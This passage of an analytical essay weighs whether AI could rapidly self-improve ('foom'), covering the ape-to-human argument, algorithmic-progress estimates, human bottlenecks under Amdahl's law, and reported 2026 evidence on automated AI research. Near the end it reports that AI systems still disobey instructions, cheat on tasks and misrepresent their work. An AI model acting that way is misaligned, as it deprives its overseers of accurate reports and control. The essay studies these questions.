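The most direct objection is that the hardware changed too. Estimates of how much larger human brains are range from about three times (Vinding, 2020, *Chimps, Humans, and AI*) to four times (Yudkowsky). Strictly speaking, the comparison shows the combined effect of better software and three or four times the hardware.

Yudkowsky replies that size alone cannot explain the gap. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if making an ape's brain four times larger had produced a human, it would probably have happened much sooner. He also argues from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking had been worth little, natural selection would have favoured saving the energy, and brains would have shrunk. They grew instead, which suggests that better organisation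 made further thinking more valuable. However, natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving children, and the extra thinking might have helped our ancestors outwit rivals rather than do anything like science.

The size objection is also weaker for a company than for an animal, because a company with a fixed stock of chips can still choose the size of each mind. It could make every AI four times as large and run about a quarter as many. But a model four times the size takes at least four times the compute to train, or about sixteen times if the training data grow in proportion. On the same chips, a three-month training run would then take one to four years. The ape argument therefore supports a foom within weeks only to the extent that the human advantage came from organisation rather than size.

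Culture is a more serious difficulty. People learn from millions of others, living and dead, while chimpanzees pass on very little. Vinding notes that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and apparently beat them at certain video games, including some with complex mazes. He lists the human ability to learn language among the main mental differences. If language and shared knowledge account for most of the gap, the first mind able to build on other people's discoveries gains enormously, but later minds can't repeat that gain. An AI trained on human writing already has that benefit.

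Yudkowsky's first reply to this objection is that culture needs minds capable of using it. He thinks chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He also doesn't think humans are far past the threshold for using culture. People pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing, while AIs might copy whole skills exactly, so humans could be only 1% of the way over the threshold rather than 99%.

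But that last 99% may be worth less than the first 1%. Suppose a group's achievement equals the number of its members times the share of their thinking that they can pass on, while a group that shares nothing achieves only what one member can. A thousand individuals who share 1% score 10, while 100 million who share nothing score 1. A thousand who share everything score 1,000, but 100 million who share 1% score a million. Starting to share knowledge can therefore transform a species, but a small group that shares perfectly can't compete with a large one that shares badly. On these assumptions, AIs would need numbers as well as better sharing.

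Finally, Yudkowsky replies that he doubts all the large thresholds lie in the past. He notes that the printing press seems to have brought gains at least as large as writing did, long after people first shared knowledge. That is a reason to expect more such gains, but printing spread knowledge between minds rather than improving individual minds. Culture is the strongest objection to the ape argument. Better individual thinking may still account for some of the distance from chimpanzees to the Moon landing, but not all of it.

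### Whether intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, rejected the idea that a brain could become arbitrarily intelligent regardless of its situation. In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), which MIRI's reply quotes at length, he argued that every intelligence is specialised. He wrote that a human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and that a clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He added that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional control over the world, so an AI with a superhuman brain wouldn't either. In his view, people's surroundings limit their intelligence more than their brains do.

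Chollet also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Aaronson, a computer scientist, dismissed this use of the theorem because it amounts to the trivial claim that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems. The world isn't random in that way. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a rule for predicting coin flips. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule learns the bias of any coin and does only slightly worse than guessing 50-50 if the coin is fair. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which the rule misses. Some methods are therefore more general than others in any world with patterns, and the theorem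 gives no reason to think that generality stops at the human level.

His argument from high-IQ people has the same weakness as the argument that genius levels off, because both use one species as evidence of a limit for all minds. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and surpassed the best players in three days, which no human could have done alone. But it played far more games than a person could in a lifetime, so part of its advantage was more thinking rather than better thinking. Go also has fixed rules, and the program could generate all the experience it needed.

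Chollet is right that a better mind still needs something to work on. Yudkowsky accepts that some experience is always necessary, but points out that the amount needn't be large. He imagines AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that their progress might speed up 50-fold rather than 1,000-fold, which is still a large gain despite the limits imposed by their surroundings. Chollet's objection matters more in astronomy, where even better thinkers have to wait for telescope observations, than in mathematics, which requires little beyond existing knowledge and time to think.

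### Testing better thinking against more thinking

Many tests of AI can't separate better thinking from more thinking. METR's timed tasks, for example, are ones that people have already completed, so a model could succeed by thinking better, faster or for longer. A more informative test is to give a weaker model many attempts at a problem and see whether it eventually matches a stronger one, which would show that more thinking was enough.

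Yue and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared language models before and after training that rewards correct answers, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when allowed many. The training had mostly made the models more likely to find solutions they could already find, which in the terms of the two theorems is the same as hiring more competent mathematicians.

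Liu and colleagues at the chip designer NVIDIA got a different result in *ProRL* (2025), after training a small model in this way for much longer. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original failed no matter how many attempts they gave it. This is closer to better thinking on the same hardware, since training didn't change the model's size.

Both experiments used problems with known answers and models much smaller than the leading ones, so they concern improvements well within the human range. To detect thinking better than von Neumann's, researchers would need problems that many able people and older AIs had tried and failed to solve. They would also need to know how much computation each attempt used, because a new model that used a thousand times as much might have succeeded only by thinking longer.

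## How much more software could get out of the same chips

Premise (3) is that large software gains remain. Researchers have roughly measured how fast AI software has been improving, but nobody has measured how much improvement is left. A fast rate doesn't settle that question, because progress can stay fast until the possible improvements run out.

### How researchers measure software efficiency

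Researchers usually measure software efficiency in training by fixing a test score and finding the least training compute that reaches it in each year. The faster that amount falls, the faster efficiency is rising.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early measurement in image recognition, in which Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt 15 open-source models and found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year. However, the measured gain depends on the target score. Old software can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so new software looks only slightly better, but it might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard score, in which case software seems to explain almost all the progress.

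For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from an equation for a model's error at predicting text:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

Here L is the error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. The researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year, so a newer model counts as larger than an older one of the same size. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for this estimate. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, which includes rewarding the model for correct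 answers.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader yardstick. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single ability score, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is the ability score, F is training compute and b is the quality of the software. The number k is how much ability a company gains from more compute. They estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share the same software. The average was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

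The yearly gain could be anywhere from 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold, because the estimate of k comes from only 12 models and differs among the three families. When k is small, extra compute accounts for less of the observed progress and software accounts for more.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures progress more directly, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, it tracks the smallest training run to have reached that score so far and fits a line through these records. The training compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

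The separate lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so a few models can greatly affect the results. xAI's Grok 3 set the first record at one score, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with much less estimated compute, a gap too large to reflect one week of software progress. In a less extreme case, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year. The final estimate, which also draws on other evidence, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

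### Why the rates differ

| Estimate | Models | Yearly gain | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | image models, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | leading language models up to 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | catching up with earlier results, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
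| Epoch AI, best guess | language models, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The highest figures come from MIRI, which measured how little compute companies need to repeat a result that someone has already achieved. This is easier than achieving it first, partly because a company that is catching up can train its model on the output of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

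A foom starts with the best AI in existence, so the company has no stronger model to copy. It could still let its AI think for a long time about each problem and train the next version to reach the same answers quickly. But distillation mostly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, and the strong scenario also requires new abilities. The estimates for leading models are therefore more relevant.

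The figures also cover different kinds of training. The threefold estimate omits post-training, which has become much more important since 2023. MIRI counts the higher scores of reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before answering, but leaves out the extra compute this takes. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected to this, and added that developers train newer models more closely for the tests. The extra compute matters to a company with fixed chips because it can run fewer copies of the model.

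Some of the differences come from statistical assumptions. The threefold estimate assumes that all companies have equally good software in any given year, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Most methods also assume that an improvement saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. In small runs, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold gain estimated for 2012 to 2023, because the largest improvements save compute mainly in large runs.

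The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tried to work out where the gains came from in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program more closely to the chips, and 8 from better training text. On these guesses, the last three, all software improvements, together cut the cost 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

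Byrnes points out that there is a limit to how well a program can be fitted to its chips, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. Improving the training text has no such obvious limit, but a company can switch from whatever pages people linked to on Reddit to carefully chosen educational pages only once.

### How far software is from its limit

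Some algorithms have already reached a limit. A simple method of sorting a million names compares almost every pair, or about 500 billion pairs. A better method needs about 20 million comparisons, 25,000 times fewer, and mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing names can do much better. According to *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), researchers improved 34% of the known families of algorithms in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms were already as good as theory allows.

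Nobody has proved a minimum of this kind for learning or reasoning, but one must exist, because no program could make a pocket calculator think like a leading scientist. In Forethought's paper on the size of a software explosion, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the distance to this effective limit in two steps, from the first AI that fully automates AI research to human learning efficiency, and from there to the limit.

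To estimate the gain from matching human learning, they assumed that a brain performs 10<sup>24</sup> operations while a person grows up and learns a profession. This is Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second multiplied by about 30 years. They assumed that a company would need 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train the AI, which would make human learning 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, more efficient. Because both numbers are uncertain, they widened the estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

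People do learn from much less data than AI models. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neural networks and graphics programming, estimates a lifetime's experience at about 10 billion tokens and thinks GPT-4 may have trained on 1,000 times as much. The difference in computation is much smaller, because a brain uses a much larger network on each piece of experience. Cannell estimates 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the brain and perhaps 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4. The gap of four orders of magnitude therefore depends heavily on assuming that full automation takes a training run about 1,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

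For the step beyond human learning, Davidson and Houlden listed seven ways to improve on how people learn.

| Improvement | Possible gain | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much more experience for a network of a given size | 10 to 100,000 | a rule for language models, applied to the brain |
| Studying only what the job requires | 3 to 10 | rough estimate of study time |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | guess |
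| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | guess |
| Combining the strengths of different people | 3 to 10 | guess |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | guess |
| Sharing thoughts directly between copies | 3 to 10 | guess |

The low ends multiply to about four orders of magnitude and the high ends to about fourteen. Davidson and Houlden thought fourteen was extremely high and that some gains might overlap, so they reduced it to ten. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives a total of six to sixteen. None of these steps is a measurement. The figure for the brain's computation is an estimate with a wide range, the size of the training run is an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden describe much of the rest as guesswork.

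The largest factor comes from applying the "Chinchilla" rule to the brain. Under this rule, a language model makes the best use of its training compute when it has about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. If the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses count as parameters, it would need 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> pieces of experience. At one piece a second, it gets only about 10<sup>9</sup> in 30 years. On this view, the brain is far too large for the amount of experience it gets, and a smaller one trained on more experience could do equally well with about 30,000 times less computation.

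James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts this. According to the notes to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a November podcast in which he talks with Davidson, the estimate implies an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. Researchers derived the rule from models that predict text, and it may not hold for a network so different in size and training. Cannell also thinks the two ways of using the same compute lead to different minds. GPT-4, which has a smaller network than a human brain and trained on far more text than a person reads, can recall more facts than any person but seems worse than a human expert at reasoning about something new.

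Without this factor, the other six multiply to a gain of 3 to 9 orders of magnitude. Matching human learning adds another 2 to 6, for a total of 5 to 15 before any reduction for overlap. Tillman's objection therefore lowers the estimate, but not close to zero.

A further problem with the list is that AI models already have some of these advantages over the brain. Their developers follow the Chinchilla rule or train on even more text, and the models' learning methods can adjust every part of a network at once, which a brain can't do. If AI still needs 10,000 times as much computation as a person, the brain must be doing something else much better. A company would have to discover what that is before it could combine the brain's strengths with those of AI.

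The estimate also goes far beyond what anyone has observed. Davidson and Houlden note that the largest well-documented reduction in the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability is about a hundredfold, for GPT-2 over three years. But they say their figures refer to getting more ability from the same training compute, rather than the same ability from less. The compute needed for a fixed ability might stop falling early, since a model needs a certain size just to store what it knows, but a company that kept its training runs large wouldn't face that limit.

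### Efficient brains and old game consoles

Cannell thinks much less room remains. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he argues that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years searching for good ways to build intelligence and reached similar solutions in distantly related animals, and that AI researchers then arrived at neural networks as well. He thinks one of these searches would probably have found a design many orders of magnitude better if one existed, and that each further year of smooth progress makes it less likely that one does.

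His other example is video games. A new generation of hardware appeared every few years, and programmers such as John Carmack soon came close to getting the most out of it. Even the cleverest programmer probably couldn't make Unreal Engine 5, a modern program for producing game graphics, run on an Atari 2600 from the 1970s. If AI follows the same pattern, people will already have found most of the software gains for a given set of chips by the time AI can look for them.

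The Atari shows that fixed hardware has limits, but it had only 128 bytes of working memory, and nobody doubts that a mind needs more. The record in AI suggests that programmers don't always approach the limits of their hardware quickly. By Byrnes's figures, software for reaching GPT-2's level improved a hundredfold in the seven years after OpenAI trained the model. Its developers were among the best in the field, yet they had not come near the limit.

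Cannell also argues from energy. In a passage he quotes, Yudkowsky estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows, and thought its software was less than 1% efficient. Cannell replies that a brain performs perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10<sup>-13</sup> joules per operation. A millionth of that is about one electronvolt, which he thinks is too little for a conventional computer to perform the operation reliably. Yudkowsky's limit would then apply only to exotic machines that nobody knows how to build at a useful size.

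Even if Cannell is right about energy, the brain could still reason inefficiently. The energy used per operation depends on hardware, while the number of operations needed to solve a problem depends on software. The slow and fast ways of sorting a million names can run on the same chip and use the same energy per comparison, but the slow way needs 25,000 times as many comparisons. Likewise, a brain could use very little energy per signal and still send far more signals than a problem requires.

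The argument from evolution bears more directly on software, but evolution worked under constraints that a company doesn't face. Each brain has to do all its learning within one lifetime, and parents can't copy what they know into their children. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit into a genome of about a billion bits. Evolution may have found the best design under those constraints without finding the best one for a data centre.

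Even if no software can learn more efficiently than a brain, a company that needed 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train its AI could still improve 10,000-fold before matching the brain's 10<sup>24</sup>. Cannell sees little room for improvement partly because he expected human-level AI to need only 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is already close to the brain. The largest training run of 2026, at almost 10<sup>27</sup> in the projection used earlier, would exceed that range, yet AI companies still employ human researchers. If his forecast was too low, AI learns less efficiently than he thought and its software has more room to improve.

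Memory access is a better reason to doubt that a company could close this gap on its existing chips. A brain stores its connections where it uses them. Cannell estimates that it reads and writes 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> bytes over 30 years, against about 10<sup>22</sup> for GPT-4's training. The figure for GPT-4 is lower because AI chips do arithmetic hundreds of times faster than they can fetch data. If people learn efficiently because their brains can access memory so readily, software alone may not reproduce that efficiency, and closing part of the four-order-of-magnitude gap would then require new hardware.

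### What 2, 6 and 16 orders of magnitude would allow

The table starts with Forethought's initial workforce running on the large 2026 data centre described earlier. The workforce and computation columns use Greenblatt's conversion of efficiency gains into more copies that are also faster and more capable. The last column instead assumes that the company puts the whole gain into a better model, and uses the average value of k from Ho and colleagues.

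| Software gain | Time at 10-fold a year | Researcher-years per year | Operations per second for each human-speed mind | Or: jumps in ability as large as GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 900,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 0 |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 2 years | 14 million | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.7 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 6 years | 3.6 billion | 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 2.2 |
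| 16 orders of magnitude | 16 years | 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 35,000 | 5.9 |

A hundredfold gain would be enough for the AIs to do more work than the world's 10 million scientists. Each mind would run on slightly less computation than the low end of Carlsmith's main range for the brain, so this doesn't require AIs to think with vastly less computation than people do. Whether each copy would also think as well as von Neumann depends on how capable the AI was before the gain. Forethought, following Greenblatt, suggests that a millionfold gain would put each AI about three times as far above the best human experts as those experts are above a typical one. At the same rate per order of magnitude, a hundredfold gain would put an AI that began as the best experts' equal about as far above them as they are above a typical expert. An AI that began as a merely competent researcher might only catch up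 with the best experts.

With a software gain of six orders of magnitude, the AI workforce would be hundreds of times larger than the human scientific workforce, but each mind would have to run on about 1/30,000 of Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, which is impossible if Cannell is right. The company could instead keep each mind large and use the gain to make it more capable, which would give it about two more jumps like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

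A gain of sixteen orders of magnitude could not all go into running more copies, because a human-speed mind would then have to run on 35,000 operations a second, fewer than a home computer of the early 1980s could perform. The gain would have to go into better minds, and in the table it equals about six jumps in ability. But Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to models no better than GPT-5, so we can infer very little from that number about what such a mind could do.

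The strong scenario therefore needs only a small part of the room for improvement that Davidson and Houlden estimate, if the AI starts at about the level of the best researchers, but it needs that part very quickly. At the tenfold yearly rate achieved by human researchers, a hundredfold gain takes two years. Software would have to improve 26 times as fast to make that gain in four weeks, and 78 times as fast to make a millionfold gain in the same period.

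## Whether AI can do AI research without people

The tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency comes from companies where people still choose the research questions and interpret the results. Software can't improve 26 times as fast if people have to do much of the work for every advance. The loop route therefore depends on premise (4), that AI can do AI research alone.

The company starts the scenario with AI that can do the intellectual work of a capable person, but that AI may not be able to do AI research without people. Most capable people couldn't run a research programme at a leading AI company. The AI could also be better than people at nine-tenths of a researcher's job but much worse at the rest, in which case the company would keep its researchers for that last tenth.

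### The slowest step

An AI research project has roughly five steps. Researchers choose a question, such as whether a new training method would save compute. They design experiments to answer it, write the code, run the experiments on the company's chips, and judge whether the results are worth using or building on.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, five of them spent judging the results. If AI does everything else instantly and people still judge the results, the project takes five days. That is 20 times as fast, and no improvement in the AI's other skills can make it faster.

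In general, if people keep a share h of the work and AI does the rest s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With h at 5% and s at 10, the project is only about 7 times as fast. As s grows, the speed-up approaches a limit of 1/h. The last column of the table applies this limit to a hundredfold software gain, which takes two years at the present rate, assuming software improves in proportion to the speed of research.

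| Share of the work left to people | Maximum speed-up | Time for a hundredfold software gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times | 1 year |
| 20% | 5 times | 5 months |
| 5% | 20 times | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 100 times | 1 week |

The company has to cut the human share below 4% to get a hundredfold gain in four weeks, and to about 1% to get a millionfold gain in the same time.

Companies already run into this limit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now produce so much code with AI that human review has become a bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later Anthropic study, which found that AI agents (programs that let a model carry out long tasks with tools) spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to reply. Infinitely fast models would therefore complete those sessions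 only 1.25 times as fast, whereas eliminating the wait for replies would make them five times as fast. The waiting slows the company less than this suggests, because one employee can run several agents at once. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves.

Running more projects in parallel doesn't remove the limit once people are busy all the time. A researcher who has to spend five days on each project can finish only 20 projects in 100 days, however many the AI has ready. The company could have AI sort the results first, so people see only the important ones. Anthropic already does this when it checks its agents for dangerous behaviour. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a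 person.

The company could also let AI make the judgements, even if it makes them badly. Suppose AI working alone finishes a project in half a day, but only one in five of its projects is as useful as a project that people help to judge. In the five days that a person would need for one project, the AI finishes ten, and two of them are useful. The company gets results twice as fast by leaving people out. But the other eight projects take up chips, so this works only if the company has compute to spare.

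### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published more figures on this than its rivals, mostly its own measurements of its own models. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, and considers the figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Its leaders estimate the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

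AI can write a large share of the code while doing a smaller share of the work. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code that has little value. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

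In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task without people. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

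Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. A model might overrate the contribution of models like itself, and staff may write more about the tasks they hand to AI. Even if the ratings are right, the index doesn't measure how much of the total time is human work, which is what matters for Amdahl's law. A supervisor might spend five minutes on one AL4 task and two days on another, and the index would count both the same.

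The number of agents doesn't seem to be holding Anthropic back. In August, about 30,000 were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Forethought's scenario starts with the same number of AI systems, but those can replace a company's researchers, while Anthropic's agents still need people to direct them.

### Which steps still need people

AI is best at writing and running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting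 code was, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The models can still be compared fairly with each other because they all started from the same code.

Anthropic's agents have also carried out a whole AI safety project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, for doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, to 100%, for matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

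AI is well suited to problems with a score, because it can try many ideas and keep those that raise the score. Its ability to choose a research direction is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had followed a poor lead, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This selection of cases favoured the models, because the researcher had chosen badly in all of them. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time.

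An automated system has also come up with its own research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). But workshops usually accept work that the main conference wouldn't, and one accepted paper can't show how often AI does good research.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities, so OpenAI isn't claiming that premise (4) holds. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

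The futurist Ramez Naam thinks OpenAI's data show that AI is still far from doing AI research without people. OpenAI recorded how often its models completed real research tasks with and without human help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could do unaided with 80% success were ones that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July's results were about the same as the seven-month average.

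If a model has an 86% chance of getting through each quarter-hour of work without help, and can't recover from mistakes, it has less than a 1% chance of getting through eight hours (0.86<sup>32</sup>). Models can often notice a mistake and try again, so their real chance is higher. But the calculation shows why a model that is useful for days at a time with a person available to help can be unable to finish a day's work alone.

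These results are very different from those on METR's timed coding tasks, where Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take people three hours. Naam takes the gap to mean that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the tests suggest, though he accepts that the tasks are not the same. Real tasks are often vaguer and depend on knowledge that only the staff have. But when a person steps in to save time, the model looks less independent than it is. The lack of improvement between January and July is harder to dismiss, unless researchers gave the models harder tasks as the models got better.

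### Whether research has sped up

If AI is taking over more of the research, AI progress should be speeding up. Employees feel that it is. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its overall progress due to AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that a doubling would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one the company observed. The post disputes this, guessing that progress would double if AI made each researcher work about five times as fast. On either estimate, the company's progress speeds up less than its researchers do, because they also need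 compute for their experiments.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with much uncertainty, and thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

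The estimate of a doubling depends on which data are used. On Anthropic's index, which combines many tests into one score, the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The tests also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for AI to learn by trial and error.

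Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision. He wrote that describing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

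METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so the pace of software progress may have more than doubled. If growing compute had supplied half of the earlier progress and kept contributing at the same rate, software would have had to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. At that rate, a hundredfold software gain would take eight months instead of two years, which is still far longer than four weeks.

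METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, so this acceleration did not come from AI working alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* does, however, quote METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Anthropic employees using the best internal model said in informal company polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees had put little thought into their answers and individual gains don't add up to a company-wide gain.

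Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report Anthropic published in August, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A naive extrapolation, thezvi writes, puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But a company can double its speed while people still do half the work, so a doubling is weak evidence about when people will no longer be needed.

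### When people might no longer be needed

Chan and colleagues include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. They write that some tentative extrapolations of recent trends suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do AI research projects that last months. They expect much more automation over the next few years, and think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that period.

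They hedge this by noting that AI systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also say that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow progress. They think productivity gains from AI haven't yet reached the level an intelligence explosion needs, though newer systems are probably getting close. The explosion they have in mind would compress years of progress "into months or less", so most of what they describe would be slower than a foom.

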